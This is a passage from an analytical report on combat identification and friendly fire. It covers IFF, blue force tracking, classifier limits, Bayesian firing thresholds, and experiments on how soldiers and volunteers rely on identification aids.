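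Ground forces had almost nothing comparable in 1991, although GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) classes 61 per cent of the Gulf War's friendly-fire incidents as ground-to-ground. The US Army's remedy was the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). A gunner taking aim sent the target an encrypted query on a very short radio wavelength. According to Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004), the system could identify a friend in less than a second at up to 5,500 metres. If the target carried BCIS, the gunner saw a flashing red dot in the sight and heard the word "Friend"; otherwise, the response was "Unknown".

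The label "unknown" was accurate, but how useful it was to a gunner depended on how many friendly vehicles carried the equipment. If nearly all of them did, the gunner had reason to be suspicious of an "unknown" vehicle. If half of them did, the other half would come up as "unknown" even when every set worked perfectly. The Office of Technology Assessment says that question-and-answer systems become useful only when virtually every platform in the theatre has one, which makes it hard to introduce them gradually.

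The Army initially planned to buy 1,520 sets of a near-term question-and-answer system, which GAO judged too few for a large operation. GAO's *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993) warned that the Army might have to discard the system a few years after fielding it, and the Pentagon put off a $25 million request while it worked out its long-term options. By 2001 GAO expected the Army's question-and-answer systems to cost more than $1 billion to develop, field and maintain. The Pentagon still had no overall design to ensure that the services' systems would work with one another or with allies' systems.

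In December 2001 the Army ended BCIS along with 16 other programmes. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001) reports that the cuts were meant to raise money for the Objective Force, the Army's planned high-technology force. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) shows about $122 million of earlier spending on the project and no development money for 2002 or 2003. The Army proposed a further $3.5 million for 2004, mostly to carry the technology over into its next generation of vehicles.

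The decision was defensible, since a partly equipped army would have paid for a system that often returned "unknown". But it came 15 months before the invasion of Iraq, and the need remained. The Marine Corps later examined a similar system for its own vehicles. AFCEA's *Marine Corps Targets Identification* cites a Joint Staff study of combat and training in the 1990s. The study found that misidentifying the target was the main cause of friendly fire from direct-fire weapons, which gunners aim at targets they can see.

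### Friendly-force tracking

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army hastily put satellite tracking devices into thousands of combat vehicles while the equipment was still in development, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017). Anyone with the right software and access codes could see the vehicles' reported positions on a map. By 2017 the Army was installing a version that was ten times faster in nearly all its combat vehicles. In the U.S. Army's *Army fields next-generation blue force tracking system*, a sergeant who had used the older version in Iraq said the new one was "a lot more instantaneous" and worked in mountains, where radios that need a line of sight do not.

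The map of friendly positions is very good for planning. A company commander who can see that another company is behind the next ridge will not call artillery onto the ridge. The map is much weaker evidence of whether one vehicle in a gunsight is friendly. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that tracking is not true identification friend or foe (IFF) because the data are not shared in real time and troops need a quicker response. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in five minutes, so a five-minute-old symbol may show it on the wrong side of a hill.

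An empty patch of map is also poor evidence that no friend is there, because a friendly unit may have no tracker or one that has stopped reporting. Soldiers plot enemy symbols by hand from what they have seen or heard, and these symbols are not updated automatically when the enemy moves.

In theory, perfect tracking would be enough to identify friendly contacts, because if you know where every friend is, any other contact is not a friend. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if the forces had either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF. Gettysburg's crew used this kind of elimination, but with an incomplete list of friends.

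### Flight plans and safe corridors

Air forces also reduce the problem by deciding in advance who may fly where. Under the traditional arrangement, missile batteries defend strips of airspace that friendly aircraft must avoid, and treat anything that enters as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross the strips through undefended corridors, and fighters defend the rest of the airspace.

Being inside a corridor and on schedule is decent evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an enemy can watch where friendly aircraft go and follow them in, so planners have to keep moving the corridors. Each time they do, a pilot or an air defence battery may still have the old version. Aircraft also leave the plan when they are damaged, short of fuel or diverted to a new task, usually when an operation is already going badly. The plan also can't protect people who haven't received it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the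 US Air Force and Navy struggled to exchange the daily list of flights because their radios were not always compatible and the list was enormous.

Patriot strained this arrangement because its long range would have covered most of the area that fighters needed over Europe. In 1991 commanders avoided this problem by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire at aircraft. Aircraft strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times, but no ground battery shot one down. Patriot also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft, which was acceptable only because the Iraqi air force was weak.

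Radar can also show where an aircraft came from. If a surveillance aircraft tracks a jet without a break from its takeoff at an enemy airfield, the jet is almost certainly hostile. But the radar may lose the jet when it passes behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft, and the next mark to appear could be either the same jet or a friendly one.

### Recognition from images, radar and emissions

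The methods described so far depend on friendly forces cooperating by replying, reporting or keeping to a plan. Recognition relies on observing the contact itself, so it can provide positive evidence that the contact is an enemy.

The oldest way to identify a contact is to look at it. Another is to listen for its transmissions, since each type of radar and radio has characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns. Radar echoes can also help identify a jet. Some of the radar energy that enters the jet's air intake bounces off the spinning blades, which shift its frequency slightly in a pattern characteristic of the engine. But knowing the engine isn't always enough to identify the aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine, while F-16s can have either of two types. The method also works only when the radar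 is at a suitable angle to the intake.

High-resolution radar is used to identify an aircraft by its shape. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 metres long, so a fighter shows up as a blob. A pulse lasting a few nanoseconds is only about a metre long, so the radar can separate the echo of the nose from that of the tail. Software then compares the echoes with a catalogue, which has to cover every aircraft of interest from every angle because a side view looks nothing like a head-on view. Some types also look alike, such as the Soviet-designed Su-27 and the American F-14 when seen head-on.

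Even a perfect match to a known type may not show which side an aircraft or tank belongs to. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different weapons, so the type was a good guide to the side. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought alongside the Americans with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. If both sides have equal numbers of a tank in the area, recognising it correctly provides no evidence of its allegiance.

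### What machine learning adds

Training adjusts a machine-learning classifier until it gives the right answers for thousands of labelled images or radar returns. It can therefore pick up differences that nobody thought to put in a catalogue, and examine every frame of video without getting tired.

Learned models can also fuse sources, combining the radar track, the IFF result, the emissions and the flight plan into one assessment. This may be the more valuable contribution. Most of the identification experts the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed thought that no single passive sensor would ever be adequate, but that a combination of several might be. A person can weigh four pieces of evidence about one contact but would struggle to do so for sixty at once.

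The third contribution is an estimate of confidence, a number such as 0.9 in place of a bare label. The number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the contacts scored 0.9 really are hostile. Calibration depends on where the system is working. Take a classifier that flags 90 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of friendly ones. If half the contacts in its trials were hostile, 95 per cent of its flags were right. Move it unchanged to a place where one contact in a hundred is hostile, and only 15 per cent of its flags will be right. The software has not got any worse, but a confidence figure carried over from the trials would be badly wrong. (How to display confidence to an operator is a separate problem.)

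Unfamiliar vehicles cause a different failure. An ordinary classifier spreads its confidence among a fixed list of classes, so it tends to label a vehicle that isn't on the list as whatever it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. Designers can add a "none of these" output, but it is hard to train one for things nobody has photographed. New examples appear constantly in war, as crews weld cages onto tanks, pile stores on the outside, and drive on with parts missing.

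Poor visibility limits how much detail a sensor can collect. Infrared passes through smoke that blocks visible light, and radar passes through rain that blocks infrared, but longer wavelengths need a larger antenna to resolve the same detail. In bad weather, the classifier therefore often has to work from a coarser image. Training on coarse images helps it interpret them, but cannot restore detail that the sensor never collected.

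When equipment is captured or used by both sides, a better classifier has the same limit as a better radar. It can correctly identify a tank as a T-72 without establishing which side is operating it. Markings may help at short range, but a captor can paint over them. The useful evidence is then where the tank came from, who it is travelling with and whether it replies, which is another reason to use fusion. A company with captured tanks also has a strong reason to tell neighbouring units about them.

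An enemy can fool the classifier. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, review experiments in which small changes to an image made a classifier mislabel it, including one in which a person fooled a classifier by wearing a printed picture. They are particularly worried about military systems adapted from public models. Developers usually retrain only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the rest remain, and an enemy can download the same public model and search for them.

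The paper bases its argument on studies of civilian systems and does not report a trial on tanks or aircraft. It dates from 2019, and image recognition has improved enormously since, so a current model may have different error rates but may still share some of the same weaknesses. An overall accuracy figure will not show which weaknesses remain. A buyer needs separate results for vehicles left out of the training data, for smoke, rain and darkness, and for vehicle types that both sides use.

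### Putting the evidence together

Bayes' rule is the right way to combine a starting estimate with new evidence. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose 10 per cent of contacts are hostile, 99 per cent of hostile contacts do not reply to IFF, and 5 per cent of friends fail to reply. How likely is a silent contact to be hostile?

Imagine 1,000 contacts. A hundred are hostile, and 99 of those are silent. The other 900 are friendly, and 45 of those are silent. So there are 144 silent contacts, of which 99 are hostile:

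P(hostile | silent) = (0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.099 / 0.144 ≈ 0.69

Even when IFF is working properly, nearly a third of the silent contacts are friends. If a fault makes 40 per cent of friends silent, there are 360 silent friends alongside the same 99 silent enemies, and the probability that a silent contact is an enemy falls to 99/459, or 0.22. A crew that does not know about the fault will still put the probability at 0.69, however carefully it reasons, because it is underestimating how many friends are silent.

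A reply is much more reliable evidence than silence, because the fault barely affects what a reply indicates but makes silence a poor guide. With the IFF working, 855 friends and one enemy reply, so the probability that a contact that replies is hostile is about 0.001. With the fault, 540 friends and one enemy reply, and the probability is still only about 0.002.

The starting estimate of how many contacts are hostile matters as much as the equipment. If only 1 per cent are hostile, a contact that fails to reply has a 0.17 probability of being hostile, even with the IFF in perfect order. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the same conclusion in 1993 about wars in which the United States dominates the air. In such wars, almost any unidentified aircraft will be friendly, so a failure to reply will probably not justify firing.

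#### Adding a classifier

In the earlier example of the faulty IFF, a silent contact has a 0.22 probability of being hostile. The classifier flags 90 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of friends, so it flags about 89 of the 99 silent enemies and 18 of the 360 silent friends. A contact that is both silent and flagged therefore has a probability of 89/107, or 0.83, of being hostile.

That large improvement depends entirely on the assumption that whatever silenced the friends had no effect on the classifier, so the 5 per cent error rate still applies to them. Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence. It requires that silence not make a false flag more likely among friends or change the chance of a correct flag among enemies.

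The classifier and the IFF result may not be independent, for several reasons. The classifier may use the IFF result as an input, which counts the missing reply twice. Both may depend on the same failing data network. A friendly jet with battle damage may have lost both its transponder and its radar and be flying oddly, so that it neither replies nor resembles anything in the training data. If the classifier flags silent friends as often as silent enemies, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 0.22.

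The maker's trial results might not show whether the classifier wrongly flags the same friends that fail to reply to IFF. Suppose the trials were run with a working IFF, and 45 of the 900 friends did not reply. A classifier with a 5 per cent error rate also flags 45 friends, who could be mostly different from the silent ones or exactly the same. The advertised error rate is the same either way, but if they are the same friends, the classifier adds nothing for a contact that has failed to reply. The question to put to the maker is how often the classifier flags friends that have not replied, and answering it requires a trial with the IFF deliberately broken.

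Correlated errors also make second opinions less informative. If two independent classifiers both flagged the contact in the example, the probability would rise from 0.83 to 0.99. If both came from the same underlying model, the second flag might add little information. Feldman and colleagues point out that a given set of data often has only one "best" model, and that relying on it everywhere creates a single point of failure. They recommend building different models for the same task, which costs more. The models need different training data, and preferably different sensors, because two networks that learned from the same photographs are likely to have the same gaps.

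### When the evidence is enough to fire

A probability does not settle whether to shoot. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_F the cost of hitting a friend and C_M the cost of missing a hostile. Firing goes wrong only if the contact is a friend, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding fire goes wrong only if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to:

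p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a hostile is ten times as bad as hitting a friend, because the missile would sink a ship with hundreds of people aboard, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.09. If hitting a friend is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91. The table applies these thresholds to the earlier examples.

| Evidence about the contact | Probability hostile | Fire if missing a hostile is 10 times worse (0.09)? | Fire if equally bad (0.50)? | Fire if hitting a friend is 10 times worse (0.91)? |
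|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | Yes | No | No |
| Silent, IFF working | 0.69 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silent, IFF faulty | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |
| Silent and flagged, IFF working, errors independent | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent and flagged, IFF faulty, errors independent | 0.83 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silent and flagged, IFF faulty, flag worthless | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |
| Replied, IFF faulty | 0.002 | No | No | No |

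The column for the 0.09 threshold shows why a ship under attack may fire on weak evidence without anybody on board being reckless. At that threshold, an aid that warns the crew about the IFF fault cuts the probability that the contact is hostile from 0.69 to 0.22, but this is still well above the level needed to fire. Only good evidence that the contact is friendly, such as a reply, would stop the shot. If mistakenly firing and mistakenly holding fire are equally harmful, the same warning reverses the decision.

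Real rules of engagement follow roughly this pattern. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier, where a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage, with the defence of a wide area. During hostilities, the Navy presumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly or at least not a threat. Area defenders usually had further layers of fighters and missiles behind them, so letting an unknown aircraft pass was less dangerous, and they wanted positive evidence that it was an enemy. A tank crew's situation is more like the carrier's, because the tank that shoots first has a substantial advantage and the crew's own lives are at stake.

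People shift their threshold intuitively. At the Army's National Training Center, friendly fire became less common as ranges shortened, because nearer targets are easier to recognise. But it became common again at very short range, because tanks only got that close in desperate, confused fighting. Air-defence gunners in exercises were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. That may be sensible if attacks come in waves, but it is a mistake if the next aircraft is a friendly one chasing the attacker.

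#### What the model leaves out

The formula treats every contact as a friend or an enemy, so it doesn't account for civilian aircraft such as airliners. The law of armed conflict also doesn't let a crew assign a value to the harm of hitting the wrong target and fire whenever the calculation favors it. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Rules of engagement may also take the choice away from the crew. In joint operations, the Air Force typically set Patriot's rules, and it wanted positive identification of an enemy before a battery fired at an aircraft, whatever the crew thought the odds were.

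The harm from each kind of mistake isn't really fixed either. Killing an ally can damage a coalition, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that some analysts think the loss of nerve among surviving troops does more harm than the deaths. Somebody has to choose the ratio between the two harms, and it would be better for a commander to choose it beforehand than for an engineer to hide it in the software's default settings.

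The most serious omission is that the crew can wait or ask. A crew that applied the 0.09 threshold literally would fire at a contact before sending an IFF query, since the starting estimate of 0.10 already exceeds the threshold. No crew would do this, because a query takes very little time and a reply would almost rule out an enemy.

Adding that option changes the answer. The silent contact with the faulty IFF has a probability of about 0.22 of being hostile. If hitting a friend counts as a loss of 1 and missing a hostile as a loss of 10, firing has an expected loss of 0.78 and holding fire 2.16. Suppose the crew can call the carrier and be sure of a correct answer, but the delay adds 5 percentage points to a real missile's chance of getting through. Asking then has an expected loss of 0.22 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.11. It remains the best choice until the delay adds about 36 percentage points.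 The true limit is lower because the carrier will not always know the answer and the radio will not always work. But an aid that gets a usable answer to the crew ten seconds sooner could prevent a shot that a more accurate classifier would not.

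## Checking whether an aid makes people shoot fewer friends

An aid can supply good evidence and still not change how people use their weapons. They may not look at it, may misread it, or may follow it when it is wrong. The direct way to test an aid is to give people the same kinds of contact with and without it and count how many friends they shoot at in each case.

The number of friends shot at can mislead on its own, because people who become more reluctant to fire will shoot at fewer friends without getting any better at recognising them. A commander can get the same result for free by ordering everyone to be more careful, so a drop in that number alone is a poor reason to buy an aid.

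### Separating better judgement from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two effects. It starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of enemies that a person fires at, and the false-hostile rate, F, which is the share of friends that the person fires at.

The theory assumes that the shooter forms an impression of how hostile each contact looks. These impressions vary, so those of enemies form one bell curve and those of friends form another, which sits lower on the scale but overlaps the first. The shooter fires at anything above some cut-off. Better information moves the curves apart, while caution only raises the cut-off.

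Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell friend from enemy. A negative c means the person is inclined to fire, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to.

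Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew without an aid fires at 80 of 100 enemies and 20 of 100 friends. Two companies each offer an aid, and with either one the crew fires at only 9 friends. With Aid A, however, it fires at only 63 enemies. For Aid A, z(0.63) is 0.33 and z(0.09) is −1.34, so:

d′ = 0.33 − (−1.34) = 1.67

c = −0.5 × (0.33 − 1.34) ≈ 0.50

| | Enemies fired at | Friends fired at | d′ | c |
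|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Aid A | 63 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Aid B | 91 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 2.68 | 0 |

Both companies could truthfully advertise that their product cut shots at friends by more than half, even though Aid A only made the crew hesitant to fire, while Aid B helped it tell friends from enemies.

People can change how cautious they are about firing without changing how well they tell friends from enemies. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had volunteers play an infantry soldier in a shooting game and varied whether the figures looked and behaved as expected. Neither F nor d′ changed significantly, but the hit rate and the bias did. When friends began to have unexpected features, the players required considerably more evidence before firing at anyone.

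### Two simulations with IFF and tracking

In 2011 Bryant and Smith used the same kind of game to test aids. Each participant guarded a fixed checkpoint while figures walked into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether they were aiming a rifle. For each friend, an enemy followed the same path in another trial, so participants could not tell friend from enemy by the route.

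Twenty-four volunteers from the laboratory and local universities did the task three times: once with no aid, once with an IFF set on the rifle, and once with a handheld tracking map that showed friends as blue dots. The IFF set had a light that turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. Both devices worked perfectly.

With either device, the volunteers shot at significantly fewer friends and hit significantly more enemies, so their d′ rose. This is the pattern of Aid B. The two devices did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, although one is used to query a single target and the other shows a whole area.

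Bryant and Smith print the formula for c given above but read positive values as readiness to fire, so this paragraph describes bias in words. Without an aid, the volunteers leaned towards holding fire. With IFF they leaned little either way, and with the map they leaned towards firing. The map users were readier to shoot but still shot at fewer friends, because they had become much better at telling who was who. The leaning towards firing did not reappear when the researchers tested an up-to-date map again, so it may have been a quirk of the first group.

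#### A ten-second delay

The second experiment tested what happens when the map is slightly out of date. Twenty-four volunteers took part, and the researchers discarded the data of one who did very badly. Everyone completed four blocks in the same order: a map that updated instantly, a map that lagged by ten seconds without warning, the same lagging map with a warning, and the instant map again.

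Shots at friends rose sharply in both delayed blocks, and the warning made no detectable difference. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend can be standing where the map shows nobody. A user who knows the map is old has reason to distrust its empty areas, but still can't see where the friend went.

When the instant map returned, shots at friends fell back to their original level, so tiredness cannot explain the rise. But the fixed order weakens the finding about warnings, because everyone had already spent a whole block with the lagging map before the warning came, and some may have noticed the lag themselves.

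Neither the hit rate nor d′ changed significantly with the delay, although a rise in F with no change in H has to lower d′. The explanation may be that the volunteers hit more than 90 per cent of enemies in every block. At hit rates that high, tiny differences in H have large effects on d′. Going from 95 to 98 per cent adds about 0.4 to d′, enough to cancel a rise in F from 5 to 11 per cent. The measured bias moved strongly towards firing, but with 23 people and so few misses, the experiment can't rule out that discrimination got worse too.

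Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary. They took it from a target for timely updates used in earlier military exercises, and note that tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

### Live ammunition

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested 12 American military police soldiers with M16 rifles on an outdoor range. Targets popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds each. Standard US Army camouflage marked a friend, and a Vietnam-era tiger-stripe pattern marked a threat. Each run presented ten threats and five friends. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, with the darkest giving conditions close to dusk.

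To use the aid, the shooter pressed a button on the rifle and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The aid identified all five friends at 100 per cent reliability and three at 60 per cent, giving "unknown" for the other two. Before each run, Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

| Light through the goggles | Friends fired at, no aid | With the 60% aid | With the 100% aid |
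|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The soldiers did not buy this improvement with caution. They missed about 13 per cent of threats with no aid, 12 per cent with the weaker aid and 9 per cent with the perfect one, and the differences were not significant. Kogler did not calculate d′, but the counts allow it. Pooled over all the shooters and goggles, d′ rises from about 1.2 without an aid to 2.0 with the weaker one, while c moves from −0.5 to −0.2. (The perfect aid has no d′ without some adjustment, because z(0) is infinite.)

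Using the aid also did not slow the soldiers down, which surprised Kogler. Pressing the button and hearing the answer took 1.9 seconds on average, but the soldiers then decided faster. They fired their first shot at a threat after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it.

The perfect score in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because when every friend answers, "unknown" can only mean an enemy and the soldier has nothing left to judge. The 60 per cent column is more useful because it resembles a force in which some transponders are missing or broken. Kogler's tables do not show which friends the soldiers fired at, but nobody using the weaker aid fired at more than two friends in any run, and the aid failed to identify exactly two. If all 38 shots at friends with that aid were at unidentified ones, the soldiers fired at 53 per cent of the unidentified friends (38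 out of 72). Without any aid, they had fired at 46 per cent of all friends.

On that reading, the aid completely protected the friends it identified but did not help the rest, who may have been slightly worse off than without it. With 12 shooters, the difference between 46 and 53 per cent is too small to be sure of, but it fits what the soldiers told Kogler after each run. They said they relied mostly on their eyes with clear goggles and mostly on the aid with dark ones. With the darkest goggles, they would have fired on 17 of the 24 friends the aid did not identify.

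### When the aid is wrong

Kogler's experiment followed a suggestion from an earlier laboratory study, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), in which 91 college students viewed 226 slides of army training land and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. At all three levels of reliability, misuse (relying on the aid too much) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little), at 27 per cent against 13 per cent.

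The two "60 per cent" aids differed greatly in overall accuracy. Kogler's gave the wrong answer only for friends, so it was right for 13 of the 15 targets in a run, or 87 per cent. The students' aid was wrong on 40 per cent of slides. The students had to find a soldier, not decide whose side the soldier was on, so their study is evidence about reliance on machines in general and only indirectly about friendly fire.

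Whether misuse or disuse causes more errors depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose the 27 per cent is the share of wrong answers that people follow, and the 13 per cent is the share of right answers that they reject. Over 1,000 slides, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 900 right answers, of which people reject 117, and 100 wrong ones, of which they follow 27. Disuse then causes over four times as many errors as misuse. With an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, people reject 78 right answers and follow 108 wrong ones. As aids improve, disuse comes to cause more errors than misuse, even if people are still more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

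In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested which kind of machine error does more damage. Their 140 participants, students and paid online workers, clicked on tanks in computer-drawn grassland scenes. An aid placed an icon above the tanks. For one group it sometimes left a tank unmarked, and for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. The share of correct marks ranged from 25 to 100 per cent.

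People were never less accurate with missing icons than with no aid, however many were missing. They searched for longer and found the tanks themselves. False icons seriously reduced accuracy. Although every tank had an icon above it, people shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people in the missing-icon group, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They also spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons grew. Both effects were worse for distant targets, where an aid is most needed.

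Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so an operator's confidence in an aid is a bad substitute for measuring results. Monfort and colleagues also worry about sensors that let soldiers adjust the sensitivity. A soldier who fears missing an enemy will turn it up, and could miss more enemies because of the resulting clutter.

This result differs from that of the experiments with IFF, in which missing marks got friends shot, because the marks stood for different things. Monfort's icons marked enemies, and a tank without an icon looked the same as it would have with no aid, so people kept searching. Kogler's signal marked friends, so hearing "unknown" gave a soldier a new reason to fire. An aid that marks enemies harms friends mostly through false marks, while an aid that marks friends harms them mostly through missing marks. A display that marks both needs separate error rates for each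 kind of mark.

### Trials with newer aids

All of these studies predate the current generation of machine learning, and their aids were simulated signals with errors the experimenters scheduled. Recent work is more informative about how people take advice from AI than about whether they shoot fewer friends.

The experiment closest to combat identification is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

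The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of better calibrated trust and suggest that military education may partly explain it.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they got 77 per cent of the aircraft right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can do a task have less reason to change their answers. The experimenters also decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the study can show when people follow advice but not whether a good classifier would prevent any friendly fire.

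Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both d′ and c. They gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help. Others received either recommendations from the language model GPT-4, which were right 70 per cent of the time, or tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and d′ were about the same in every group. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their c was lower than the unaided group's by 0.19, and by 0.34 if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who only explored the evidence needed about as much of it as the unaided group, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received a recommendation without an explanation.

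Solving a word puzzle is very different from deciding whether to fire. But if c fell by the same 0.34 in the invented example, the crew would fire at 31 in 100 friends instead of 20, and at 88 in 100 enemies instead of 80. A test that reported only overall accuracy would show almost no change. Knowing more about the subject raised people's d′ but did not reduce the shift in c.

Other recent trials measure different things. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) reports that people with military training did better at a simulated mission commander's job when prompts about where to look came through more than one sense than when they were only visual. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, describes a US Air Force experiment in which machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and 30 times as many options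 as teams of people working alone. Speed is valuable if it leaves time to check a contact, but it does not measure H or F. No published trial seems to have counted the friends soldiers fire at with and without a learned classifier.

### From the laboratory to combat

The most transferable result is that reliably marking friends protects the friends who are marked. The effect was large both for volunteers at a computer and for soldiers with live ammunition. Both settings also support the finding that gaps and delays in the marking are dangerous. That finding agrees with what happened on Gettysburg, where the crew took a missing reply as a sign of a missile.

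Rates of misuse and disuse generalize less well. Most were measured in students, and the West Point comparison suggests that people with different training and skill respond differently to the same advice. The aids' errors were also simulated. Kogler's aid failed on two friends in five, whether or not they were hard to see, so a soldier with clear goggles could often catch the mistake. A learned classifier is likely to fail on contacts that are distant, half hidden or unusual, which are hard for people too. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well a human can catch the machine's mistakes.

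Nobody in these experiments was in danger, which mostly affects the bias (c). In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, players were so worried about shooting friends that they held back too much. For the main experiments, the researchers told them that any enemy who got past would attack an orphanage. If instructions can shift the bias, fear of being killed can presumably shift it further. Laboratory estimates of d′ may be roughly right for soldiers in combat, at least when they are rested, but those of c mostly reflect the instructions.

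#### The mix of friends and enemies

The proportion of enemies also affects the bias, and here it is possible to work out by how much. The earlier rule for when to fire, which weighs the cost of hitting a friend (C_F) against the cost of missing a hostile (C_M), also gives the best cut-off. If the two bell curves have the same width, it is:

c = ln[(friends ÷ enemies) × (C_F ÷ C_M)] ÷ d′

Kogler's range had five friends for every ten threats. If shooting a friend and missing a threat are treated as equally bad, the formula gives an optimal c of about −0.57 at the unaided d′ of 1.2. The soldiers' actual c was −0.51. Their readiness to fire, which led them to shoot at nearly half the friends, was therefore close to optimal for that mix of targets.

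Now suppose the same soldiers, with the same eyesight, meet 900 friends and 100 enemies. The best cut-off rises to about 1.8. They would fire at only about 7 of the friends and 11 of the enemies, because with so few enemies, firing is rarely worth the risk.

If the soldiers have an aid that identifies 60 per cent of friends, as Kogler's did, 540 of the 900 friends are safe. The remaining 460 contacts are 360 friends and 100 enemies. Each is now more likely to be an enemy, so the best cut-off for firing falls to about 1.1. The soldiers fire at 32 enemies instead of 11, and at about 17 friends instead of 7. Total mistakes, including missed enemies, fall from 96 to 85, but friendly fire more than doubles.

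This calculation assumes ideal shooters who consider the two mistakes equally bad, and real shooters may not adjust their cut-off so neatly. If they kept the old cut-off of 1.8, the aid would reduce the number of friends they fired at from 7 to about 3 but would not help them hit more enemies. A unit can use the same improvement in information to fire at fewer friends or to hit more enemies, and which it does depends on its rules for opening fire as much as on the aid.

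## Helping operators know when to rely on an aid

To get the most from an aid, an operator has to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, usually without knowing which is the case. Nobody can do this perfectly, but operators can learn the conditions in which the aid does better than a person and make a habit of asking whether those conditions still hold.

### Why people rely on aids too much or too little

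Automation bias begins as a reasonable way to save effort. An operator who has checked an aid fifty times and found it right every time stops checking, because there is other work to do. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the aid raised no alarm. They also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Although a better aid makes fewer mistakes, people are therefore less likely to catch them.

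Disuse often comes from operators' confidence in their own skill. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of US Army drone operators who reject a highly reliable automatic landing system and land the aircraft themselves, using a long checklist that leaves more room for error. Disuse can also get civilians killed. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

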